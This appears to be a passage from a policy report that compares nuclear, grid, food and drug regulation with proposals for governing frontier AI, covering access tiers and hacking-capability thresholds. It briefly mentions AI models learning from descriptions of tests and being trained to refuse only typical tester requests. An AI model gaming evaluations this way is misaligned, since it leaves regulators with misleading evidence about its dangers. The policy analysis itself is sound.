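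Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left in 1988. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depends partly on utilities knowing that the NRC can step in.

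Safety improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found corrosion that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

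INPO keeps its findings confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because INPO might otherwise stop sharing them. The secrecy is tolerable because the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and publishes what they find. If SAFA kept its ratings secret, a hospital choosing a model would have no equivalent public record to consult.

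### NERC and the 2003 blackout

The electricity industry started with voluntary rules. Utilities set up the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout that affected 30 million people. It wrote rules for running the grid but couldn't punish anyone for breaking them. By the late 1990s, NERC itself was asking Congress for enforceable rules.

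On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, sagged into overgrown trees in Ohio and failed. The alarm software in the company's control room had stopped working, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was or warn neighbouring grid operators in time. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario, and 50 million people lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated NERC's voluntary rules, and recommended making the rules mandatory.

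Congress made reliability standards for the electric grid mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Industry teams still write the standards for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and a draft needs a two-thirds vote, weighted so that no one part of the industry can pass it alone. The draft then goes to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can approve it or send it back but can't rewrite it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. The 2005 act allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for companies that break the rules. FERC must approve NERC's budget, and electricity customers ultimately pay for it, so a utility can't punish NERC by withholding money.

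The act already addressed part of the problem in the Alpine case. A NERC penalty can't take effect until 31 days after NERC notifies FERC, which gives the agency time to step in.

FERC cannot rewrite a standard, which may be a weakness to avoid in a law on AI. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a private horse-racing authority because the FTC could reject its rules but not change them. Within six weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the authority's rules. The SEC already has the same power over FINRA's rules.

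NERC can write rules quickly when FERC sets a deadline. After gunmen knocked out 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. Without a deadline, NERC has sometimes been much slower. After cold weather caused large power cuts in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that power plants prepare better for winter, but NERC relied on voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze cut power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023.

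### What made the three bodies effective

None of the three industry bodies decides alone whether a dangerous new product may go on sale. In nuclear power, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, while the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects how well utilities run them. In electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes rules for running the grid. In finance, companies that want to sell new shares to the public normally register them with a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. These cases therefore give more support to letting an industry body write technical rules and carry out inspections than to letting it decide which models to release.

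Four conditions help to explain how well each body worked.

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | NERC | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A public agency can overrule the body or act against firms itself | Yes, the SEC | Yes, the NRC | Yes, FERC | Not under the plan for SAFA |
| Firms can't opt out | Yes, by law | Yes, in practice | Yes, by law | No |
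| Outsiders can see failures | Often late | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |

FINRA meets the second and third conditions about as well as NERC does, but its critics have more to complain about than NERC's do. The first condition may explain some of the difference. When one broker cheats its customers, a rival may lose some public trust but may also gain those customers.

### Shared losses among AI developers

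AI developers have some reason to fear each other's mistakes. OpenAI had to limit its GPT-5.6 launch two weeks after the government restricted Anthropic's models. After a break-in by OpenAI's agents, Australia planned a regulator that would cover other frontier developers too. But AI developers can also gain customers from a competitor's trouble. Claude Fable 5's users could switch to a competitor while it was offline, whereas in 1979 a utility in Ohio couldn't take over the customers of a damaged nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

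The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noticed a similar difference when it recommended that oil companies create their own version of INPO. Oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology, so they have less reason than nuclear operators to share what they know. The commission also advised them to keep the new body separate from their lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the institute. SAFA's founders lobby governments on AI rules, so SAFA's staff and board would need to be separate from that work.

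A legislature could make developers share losses, as Congress did for nuclear operators. If five developers each had to pay up to $1 billion towards the damage when a model from any of them caused a catastrophe, each would have a strong reason to ask what the other four were about to release and to report a competitor that was neglecting safety. The nuclear law also limits operators' total liability, which weakens their incentive to prevent the largest accidents, but an AI law need not include that limit. Loss sharing would work badly for attacks that nobody could trace to a particular model.

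### Oversight, membership and visible failures

In July the White House was considering an AI body under the SEC's supervision, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but the 2005 act gave FERC similar power over NERC. Congress could choose an agency that knows more about hacking and biological weapons than the SEC does. This expertise matters because an agency that can't understand a test result is unlikely to overrule the body that produced it.

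Congress could easily make membership compulsory, but SAFA would find it difficult. Insurers helped INPO, and AI insurers could likewise refuse to cover a developer that didn't join. But a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could choose to go without insurance. Every nuclear operator also joined INPO from the start, whereas Zuckerberg has rejected even voluntary coordination on AI.

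Failures are also harder to see in AI than in electricity. Fifty million people knew about the 2003 blackout the same day, and engineers could trace it to particular lines. A company whose customer data is stolen may not find out for months, and may never learn whether the thief used an AI model. Nuclear operators report every automatic shutdown to the NRC, so a plant with growing problems can attract attention before anyone gets hurt. The mandatory AI incident reports that Jay Clayton was considering in the autumn could provide similar data if they covered near misses as well as harm, and if every developer counted both the same way.

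## What food standards show about separating science from the decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both estimates how dangerous a reactor is and decides how much danger to allow. For international food standards, by contrast, independent scientists estimate the risk from a chemical in food, and governments then decide how much of it to allow. British MPs have proposed a similar split for AI, in which AISI would supply the evidence and ministers would decide which risks to accept.

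### How Codex writes a standard

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, or Codex, writes food standards for two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023) lists its aims as protecting consumers' health and ensuring fair practices in the food trade.

Only governments can be full members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission. Under its rules, each country has one vote, and the EU can vote on behalf of its member states that are present. Industry and consumer groups may attend as observers but cannot vote. Members must try to reach consensus on a standard and may vote on it only if they fail.

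The manual sets out eight steps. Codex first decides that it needs a standard, and its secretariat arranges a draft. Governments and observers comment, a specialist committee revises the text, and Codex adopts it provisionally. A second round of comments and revision follows before the final decision. The process should normally take no more than five years. CSIS's *Bringing Global Food Safety Standards to Local Food Systems* acknowledges that Codex has a reputation for being slow and more interested in trade than in consumers, but praises its rapid work on hygiene in traditional food markets.

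The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) provides the science for additives and veterinary drugs. The manual says that FAO and WHO should choose competent, independent members from every region. JECFA must explain its assumptions and the uncertainty in its estimates, and it may not discuss how its findings would affect trade. The Codex committees that propose limits must start from JECFA's assessment. They must disclose anything else they rely on and give their reasons.

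The Codex working principles, published by FAO, say that separating science from the decision protects the integrity of the science, avoids confusion about who does what, and reduces conflicts of interest. They add that the two sides still need to talk to each other.

Britain's experience with mad cow disease shows why the separation matters. In the 1980s and 1990s, one ministry was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers. Ministers told the public that beef was safe until March 1996, when the government accepted that the cattle disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The human disease has killed more than 170 people in Britain. The EU later created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, and left the decisions to politicians and officials. CAISI was set up inside the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American business,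 so its independence raises a similar concern.

### From a no-effect dose to a legal limit

JECFA usually tries to set an acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount of a substance that a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The calculation normally starts with animals. Suppose researchers give groups of rats 0, 10, 50 or 250 milligrams of an additive a day per kilogram of body weight, and only the rats on the highest dose develop liver damage. The no-effect dose is 50. The scientists divide it by a safety factor, usually 100:

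ADI = no-effect dose ÷ safety factor = 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day

A person who weighs 60 kilograms could therefore consume 30 milligrams a day.

The factor of 100 assumes that people may be ten times as sensitive as rats, and that some people may be ten times as sensitive as others. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed it in 1954 as a rule of thumb. It has lasted because it is simple and seems cautious enough, although nobody has derived it separately for most chemicals.

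Scientists also have to make judgements before they reach the division, such as whether a slightly enlarged liver counts as harm. In the rat experiment, damage could begin anywhere between 50 and 250 milligrams, and their answer depends on which doses they chose to test.

JECFA's intake limit for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, depended heavily on one small study. Because the drug can speed up the heart, JECFA relied on a test in six healthy men, which found no effect at 67 micrograms per kilogram. JECFA divided that dose by a safety factor of 50, which is the usual 10 for differences between people multiplied by 5 for weaknesses in the study. The result was 1.34 micrograms per kilogram, which JECFA rounded down to 1.

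Six people are too few to reveal an uncommon reaction. If a dose affected one person in 20, a study of six would miss the effect about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The larger safety factor allows for this, but JECFA could not have calculated that the right number was 5 rather than 3 or 20.

The ADI then has to be converted into a limit that inspectors can check in meat. For ractopamine, FAO (2012) lists maximum residues of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver and 50 grams of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would take in 11.5 micrograms of the drug, compared with an ADI of 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. This calculation leaves out the drug's breakdown products, but it shows that the limits leave a wide margin if the ADI is right.

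### How trade law gives a voluntary standard force

Codex standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, gives them legal weight. It requires WTO members to base their food rules on international standards where these exist, and names Codex as the source. The WTO presumes that a rule which conforms to a Codex standard is lawful. A country may set a stricter rule, but it must be able to justify it with a scientific risk assessment.

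In 1995 Codex adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, although the EU banned beef from cattle treated with them. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO found that the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, so in 1999 the WTO let the United States impose extra duties on $116.8 million of European trade a year.

A Codex standard can therefore make a strict national rule expensive to maintain without forcing the country to abandon it. WTO law has no equivalent clause naming an AI standards body.

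### The 2012 vote on ractopamine

American farmers could use ractopamine, while the EU and China banned it. In *EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), a US government paper, the American Institute in Taiwan complained that the EU had tried to block residue limits for the drug, first in committee and then in Codex itself.

After members failed to agree in 2010, the chairperson set up an informal group to look for a compromise. Its 11 members included the United States, the EU, China and Brazil, according to an extract from the official report published by the University of Reading. An animal-medicine trade federation and a consumer organisation took part as observers. The group met several times but found no solution that everyone could accept.

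In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), from the US Department of Agriculture, records three ballots:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should the votes be secret, as the EU had requested? | 92 | 41 |
| Should members vote on adopting the limits? | 68 | 64 |
| Should Codex adopt the limits? | 69 | 67 |

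WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final result and reports that seven members abstained. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

The disagreement was only partly about values. The US delegation said JECFA had resolved the scientific issues, except for a limit on lung tissue, and that opponents mainly had "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns". Some objections fit that description, since a European shopper can dislike growth drugs in meat even if the residues are harmless.

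But the EU also disputed the science. *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that the EU's objections came mainly from EFSA's review of JECFA's work. In 2009 EFSA had concluded that the study of six men was too weak to support any ADI. JECFA reviewed the same study and decided that a larger safety factor was enough. The two bodies differed over how much evidence they needed to set an ADI, which is partly a question about how cautious to be.

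Scientists still had to make judgements after the science was separated from the decision, but outsiders could see where JECFA and EFSA disagreed because both had published their reasoning. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, it published no assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

The vote settled little in practice. The EU kept its ban and called the result regrettable. It argued that "for standards to be universally applicable, they also need to be universally accepted", as quoted in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012). The limits would probably make it easier for exporters to challenge national bans at the WTO, according to Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012). The head of the American Feed Industry Association welcomed the decision as a victory for science and said it was only the third such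 vote in Codex's 49 years, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). Even the US delegation thought votes should be a rare exception.

The secret ballot also prevented people from finding out how their own government had voted, which weakens the main argument for giving governments the decision.

At the same meeting, members argued over whether JECFA should study zilpaterol, a similar drug. The EU and others said an assessment would waste money because they would block any resulting limits. The US delegation replied that nobody should prejudge a substance before the scientists had examined it. Codex sent the drug to JECFA and adopted limits for it in 2023, again after a vote. An AI testing office could face similar pressure, since politicians who can't change its results may still try to choose what it tests.

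Money can also influence the scientists' agenda. In 2012 the United States and the EU jointly warned that the expert committees needed more funding and raised the possibility of accepting it from non-government sources. Codex asked a subcommittee to look into this, and members recognised that any such funding must not compromise the experts' independence.

### Ingredients that companies judge for themselves

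US law often lets food companies make the first judgement on safety. Since 1958 a new food additive has needed FDA approval, but an ingredient is exempt if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe (GRAS). Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* explains that people originally understood this exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour. Companies later used it for many new ingredients. A company can convene its own experts, conclude that an ingredient is GRAS and start selling it without telling the FDA.

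According to Mondaq's *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule On Substances*, an ingredient not widely used before 1958 needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as an additive that goes through FDA approval. But the company itself decides whether its evidence meets that standard, much as an AI developer decides whether its safeguards satisfy its own framework.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, Neltner, Maffini and colleagues (2013) examined who had made these judgements. They studied 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, and used criteria from an Institute of Medicine committee to identify conflicts of interest.

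| Who judged the ingredient safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 13% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 64% |
| Experts chosen by an independent third party | 0% |

The Food Packaging Forum reports that one person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, or 44% of them. In NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*, an industry expert replied that the critics should be pleased to see such an eminent toxicologist involved. That is a fair point about his competence, but a company that can choose its panelists will tend to hire someone who has been easy to work with before, even if nobody intends to bias the result.

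The study measured conflicts of interest, not the safety of the ingredients. It also covered only the judgements that companies chose to send to the FDA. Holland & Knight estimates that at least 1,000 substances had entered the food supply without a notice by 2011, and nobody outside the companies knows who judged their safety.

Voluntary notice also lets a company avoid an unwelcome answer. When FDA scientists raise questions, the company can withdraw its notice and may still sell the ingredient. Companies had withdrawn about 15% of notices by 2013.

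In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil-and-leek product made by Daily Harvest, and 133 of them went to hospital. The company blamed tara flour, an ingredient the FDA had never evaluated. In 2024 the agency concluded that tara flour did not meet the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) standard.

### The FDA's 2026 proposal

On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notices compulsory. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) describes this as a change to an arrangement that has lasted nearly 70 years. Companies would have to tell the agency why they consider an ingredient GRAS, but they would not have to wait for its approval and could go on selling the ingredient during the review.

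For ingredients already on sale, companies could initially send a shorter notice without the safety data, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). The FDA is accepting comments until 9 December 2026. If it adopts the rule, companies will have about 20 months from publication to meet the main requirement, based on the dates in National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*.

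The penalty for not notifying the FDA looks weak. Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that a company that sent no notice could still sell its ingredient, though the FDA would be more likely to investigate it. The article also raises doubts about whether the agency has the legal power to require notices and enough staff to read them. The FDA wants up to 360 days for each review, instead of the current 180.

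California's SB 53 similarly lets AI developers make the judgement themselves but requires them to disclose it. Disclosure would have helped with tara flour only if an FDA scientist had read the notice and spotted the problem before people fell ill. An AI office that received dozens of model reports a year and had no power to delay a release would have to read them very quickly to catch a problem in time.

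### Limits that meat plants set for themselves

Meat plants also set their own limits, but government inspectors check whether they keep to them. The system is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant lists the hazards at each stage of its work, identifies the steps where it can control them, and sets a critical limit for each of those steps. A plant that cooks chicken might require the centre of every piece to reach 74°C. Staff measure and record the temperature, and recook or throw away anything that misses the limit. Inspectors check the plan and the records, and watch the work.

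The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began to require this in 1998, five years after undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak that killed four children. It also tested plants' products for *Salmonella*, which provides some evidence of the requirement's effect. In the mid-1990s about 20% of tested chicken carcasses carried the bacteria. The share fell to around 10% by 2000, then rose to 16% in 2005.

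HACCP's effect on people's health is less clear. US health officials estimated that infections with *E. coli* O157:H7 were 42% lower in 2004 than in 1996–98, but *Salmonella* infections were only 8% lower. The drop in *E. coli* infections cannot all be attributed to HACCP, because USDA had also banned that strain from ground beef in 1994 and restaurants had started cooking hamburgers more thoroughly.

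A 2001 court case showed the limits of checking a company against its own plan. Supreme Beef, a Texas company, failed three rounds of *Salmonella* tests on its ground beef. In the first round, 47% of samples were positive, against a government standard of 7.5%. USDA tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. A federal appeals court ruled that USDA could not do so because of the test results alone, since the bacteria might have arrived in meat the company bought. USDA could still punish a plant for dirty conditions or a bad plan.

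In 2024, USDA proposed a stronger standard that would have barred the sale of raw poultry if it had more than a set level of *Salmonella* and contained certain dangerous strains. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after industry objections.

Inspectors can also find problems without preventing harm. In 2024, meat from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia caused a *Listeria* outbreak that killed ten people. Inspectors had recorded 69 violations there over the previous year, including mould and insects, but the plant stayed open until the outbreak.

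A regulator that can only hold AI developers to frameworks they wrote themselves would be in the position USDA was in with Supreme Beef. HACCP at least provides inspectors in the plant and test results that the company does not control, and most AI laws so far provide neither.

### Food safety as a model for AI

Some writers on AI governance have borrowed from food safety. *TASRA* (2023), a study of AI risks to whole societies, argues that governments will eventually have to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) uses the example of the EU's meat rules, which require farmers and abattoirs to share information about risks, much as an AI developer could have to warn the businesses that build on its model. It also mentions the more sceptical view that regulators sometimes use the language of risk to make their choices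 look legitimate.

The most useful idea for capability thresholds comes from Codex, which recognises that risk assessment involves choices and calls for written guidelines on them so that scientists don't improvise. In its manual, Codex calls these guidelines a risk assessment policy. An AI version could divide the choices involved in setting a threshold for hacking capability as follows.

| Choice in food safety | Equivalent for a hacking threshold | Who could make it |
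|---|---|---|
| Which effects count as harm | Whether taking over an undefended network counts | The government, with technical advice |
| Which doses to test, and on how many animals | The test network, number of attempts and computing budget | The testing office, under rules published in advance |
| How much people eat | How many attackers would use the model, and against whom | The testing office, with help from intelligence agencies |
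| The safety factor | How far below the dangerous level restrictions should begin | The government, after the testers explain their uncertainty |

The required success rate is another such choice, since it can determine whether a model like Claude Mythos Preview crosses the threshold. If the government set the rate before the test, neither the developer nor an official could pick one afterward to get the result they wanted.

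A published safety factor would also show how much caution was built into the limit. Suppose ministers decided that a model should not go on general sale if it takes over a defended network in half its attempts. With a factor of five, restrictions would begin at 10%. Developers could then argue that five was too strict, and security experts that it was too lenient.

### Where the comparison fails

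That factor of five would be a guess. Toxicologists have decades of experience with how much people and animals differ, and they can usually watch harm increase as the dose rises. AI testers have no such dose-response curve. They can see a model complete more tasks when they give it more computing power, but a benchmark score does not measure harms such as injuries or stolen money. A rise from 80 to 85 points might make no difference to attackers, or it might mean the model can help them with the one step they could not manage before. Testers therefore have no reliable way to find a no-effect score.

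AI hazards also change much faster than food hazards. Ractopamine was the same molecule in 2012 as when JECFA assessed it in 2004, so the eight-year-old assessment still described the product. A developer can retrain an AI model after it is tested, and users can connect it to new tools. Bacteria do evolve, which makes HACCP a somewhat better comparison than chemical limits, but unlike AI models, they can't learn from written descriptions of the tests.

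People in the food industry sometimes cheat on tests. Before 2008, Chinese milk buyers tested for protein by measuring nitrogen. Suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, so the milk would pass. At least six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, cites this scandal. An AI developer could get a similarly misleading test result without bad intent if it trained a model to refuse the kinds of request that testers usually try but left it willing to answer others.

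Food regulators also assume that the person at risk is the one who eats the food. JECFA can estimate how much pork people eat and set a limit that protects even those who eat a lot. The victims of a hacking model are usually not its users, and the average user matters very little because a single user can do so much damage. If a million people use a model to repair software and one uses it to disable a hospital, that one person may account for most of the harm. A developer that sells advanced hacking tools therefore has to consider whether its customers can be trusted, which Codex does not have to do for people who buy pork.

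## What medicines regulation shows about approval and restricted access

Medicines regulators, unlike Codex, sometimes have to decide whom to trust with a product. In the United States, a company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new drug, and the FDA restricts some drugs to doctors, pharmacies and patients enrolled in a special programme. These programmes are the closest existing counterpart to the access tiers that AI developers introduced in 2026.

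### What a company must show before it sells a drug

Congress first made companies submit new drugs to the FDA in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Under that law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

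In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Companies also have to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works.

Executive Order 14409 follows the older default, since the developer can go ahead with a release once the officials' 30 days are up. The officials cannot block a release, so they have even less power than the FDA had in 1938.

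A drug company normally collects its evidence in stages.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | What the company wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Nobody | Whether the drug is safe enough to try in people |
| Phase 1 | About 20 to 100 volunteers | What the body does with it, and which doses people tolerate |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and its common side effects |
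| Phase 3 | Usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it does better than a placebo or an existing treatment |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Which rarer side effects the trials missed |

The FDA can intervene before anyone takes a drug, because the company must submit its animal results and wait 30 days before starting phase 1. About one drug in ten that enters phase 1 is eventually approved. The FDA's preliminary figures for applications filed in the 2024 financial year show that it approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones at the first attempt.

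The company has to prove its case at every stage. In *What Does the FDA Do?*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, contrasts this with laws that authorities enforce only after something goes wrong. It points out that such laws leave the hardest work to agencies with few resources, often long after the harm is done.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's laboratory trial on AI help with biological weapons gave ambiguous results, and the company decided for itself how to respond. A drug company whose trial results are ambiguous normally has to run another trial before it can sell the drug.

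### Aducanumab and its advisory committee

The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts on difficult decisions. The committee hears from the company, the FDA's reviewers and the public, usually in an open meeting. It then votes on questions the FDA has written, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen later analysed more data, a high dose appeared to slow patients' decline by about 22% in one trial, EMERGE. The other trial, ENGAGE, had the same design but showed no benefit.

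In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the EMERGE trial, viewed without the ENGAGE trial, provided strong evidence that aducanumab worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. According to RAPS's *FDA approves aducanumab for use in Alzheimer's disease*, some members objected to the question because it asked them to set aside the trial that had failed. The FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, had found "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing".

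The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which does not require a company to show a clinical benefit first. The drug cleared clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the FDA considered reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had told the committee that it was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the experts had not voted on the reasoning behind the approval. Three of them resigned afterward, Drug Discovery and Development reported.

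FDA reviewers had also tried to rebut the committee's criticisms. They cited results from two similar drugs that were still in trials, one from Eli Lilly and one from Biogen itself and its partner Eisai, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Both drugs later slowed patients' decline modestly in large trials and received full approval, which makes the reviewers' argument look stronger but doesn't show that aducanumab worked.

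After an 18-month investigation, the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees (2022) found that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges in a year while they analysed the trials together, according to a summary by the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2023). The FDA failed to properly document at least 66 of its calls and email exchanges with the company. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, which was supposed to give independent advice on Biogen's application.

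A government inspector then checked whether aducanumab was typical. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) found problems with 3 of the 24 accelerated approvals it examined, including aducanumab. The rate across all accelerated approvals is probably lower than one in eight, because the inspector picked 10 of the 24 because people had raised concerns about them, as AJMC (2025) explains. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the inspector found no systemic failure. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its contacts with companies, but refused to set criteria for sending more cases to an internal review council.

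So FDA officials make the final decision, and outside experts can't overrule them. But the committee had voted in public and Massie had put his disagreement in writing, which gave Congress a record to investigate. An AI agency could adopt both practices even if some of its evidence were secret. A committee with security clearance could publish its vote and a short explanation without revealing the test questions.

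Aducanumab faced a second check that the FDA did not control. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in approved trials. Few people took it, and Biogen withdrew it in January 2024. Large buyers of AI, such as government departments and hospital chains, could similarly refuse a model that had passed an official review on weak evidence, though that would not stop criminals from buying it.

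### How the FDA restricts a drug it has approved

Some drugs are useful enough to allow but too dangerous for ordinary sale. A 2007 law lets the FDA require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when it considers one necessary for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. The manufacturer designs and runs the programme, and the FDA must approve it.

A mild Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) might only require the company to send doctors information. A strict one can require doctors and pharmacies to get certified, or patients to enrol in a register or take a laboratory test before each supply. By law, the FDA must also keep these requirements in proportion to the risk and not make access too hard for patients, especially those in rural areas.

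Clozapine had one of the best-known restricted programmes. It treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. But in roughly one patient in a hundred it causes severe neutropenia, a collapse in the number of infection-fighting white blood cells, which can kill. The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests. Under the later REMS, a prescription went through five steps:

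1. The doctor took a short course and test, and registered with the programme.
2. The doctor enrolled the patient.
3. The patient had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and then every month.
4. The doctor reported the results to the programme.
5. A certified pharmacy checked the patient's enrolment and blood count before it handed over the tablets.

The programme normally required patients to have at least 1,500 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, per microlitre of blood to start treatment. But many healthy people of African descent naturally have lower counts, so the threshold excluded some patients who were in no special danger. In 2015 the FDA set a separate threshold of 1,000 for patients with these naturally lower counts. AI developers could make a similar mistake in vetting customers if they required every applicant to have a large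 security department, which would keep out small hospitals that pose no particular risk.

Restrictions can also help a company make money. When clozapine first went on sale, its manufacturer, Sandoz, sold it only with blood tests from a chosen partner, for almost $9,000 a year. State governments and the Federal Trade Commission objected that this broke competition law, and Sandoz began to sell the drug separately.

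### How the clozapine restrictions ended

The clozapine programme broke down in November 2021, when it moved to a new computer system. Doctors and pharmacists couldn't register or get through to its help line, and patients risked a sudden break in treatment, which can bring psychosis back. Within days the FDA said it would not act against pharmacies that dispensed clozapine without the programme's authorisation. The agency was still not taking action against them when it began to reconsider the programme in September 2023, according to its *Information on Clozapine*.

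The FDA (2025) says that in making the decision it asked whether the danger had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they tested patients. It searched its database of side effects and ran studies with a Boston hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Together the evidence covered 20 years.

The FDA took its findings to a joint meeting of two advisory committees in November 2024. Patients and carers told the committees that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. Members generally agreed that doctors should continue the blood tests, but voted 14 to 1 that the programme no longer needed to collect the results.

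This time the FDA followed the advice. In February 2025 it said it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine safety programme. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) credits the decision to a long campaign. AAPP's *Clozapine REMS Issues Updates on REMS Elimination* (2025) explains that the manufacturers then had to apply to change the terms of their approvals. The restrictions formally ended on 13 June.

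Clozapine is as dangerous as before, but the FDA lifted the restrictions because it thought doctors had learned to manage the danger and a warning on the label would be enough. ASCP, a society for specialists in psychiatric drugs, points out that doctors can now base decisions about testing on each patient's welfare (ASCP, 2025). Some will presumably test too rarely, and the FDA accepted that risk in return for easier access.

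An AI developer could widen access to a hacking capability for a similar reason. The model would be as capable as before, but software companies might have repaired most of the flaws it could find, or hospitals might have installed better defences. The developer would need evidence of such changes, and someone else should check it.

### Access tiers compared with a REMS

| | Clozapine until 2025 | AI approved-user programmes in 2026 |
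|---|---|---|
| Who set the rules | The manufacturers, with FDA approval | Developers, later with the administration's involvement |
| Who could join | Any doctor, pharmacy or patient who met published requirements | Organisations that the developer or officials chose |
| Who faced most of the danger | The patient | People outside the programme |
| How the limits could end | A public review of evidence and a formal change to the drug's approval | The developer or officials decided |

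AI programmes have most to learn from the second row. A doctor in a small town needed only a certificate to prescribe clozapine, not a contact at Sandoz. De Mooy found no equivalent published criteria for access to AI models. If developers published their requirements and admitted everyone who met them, they would have less room to favour their best customers. A programme for advanced hacking tools might require an applicant to prove its identity, name the systems it may test, and record what its staff do.

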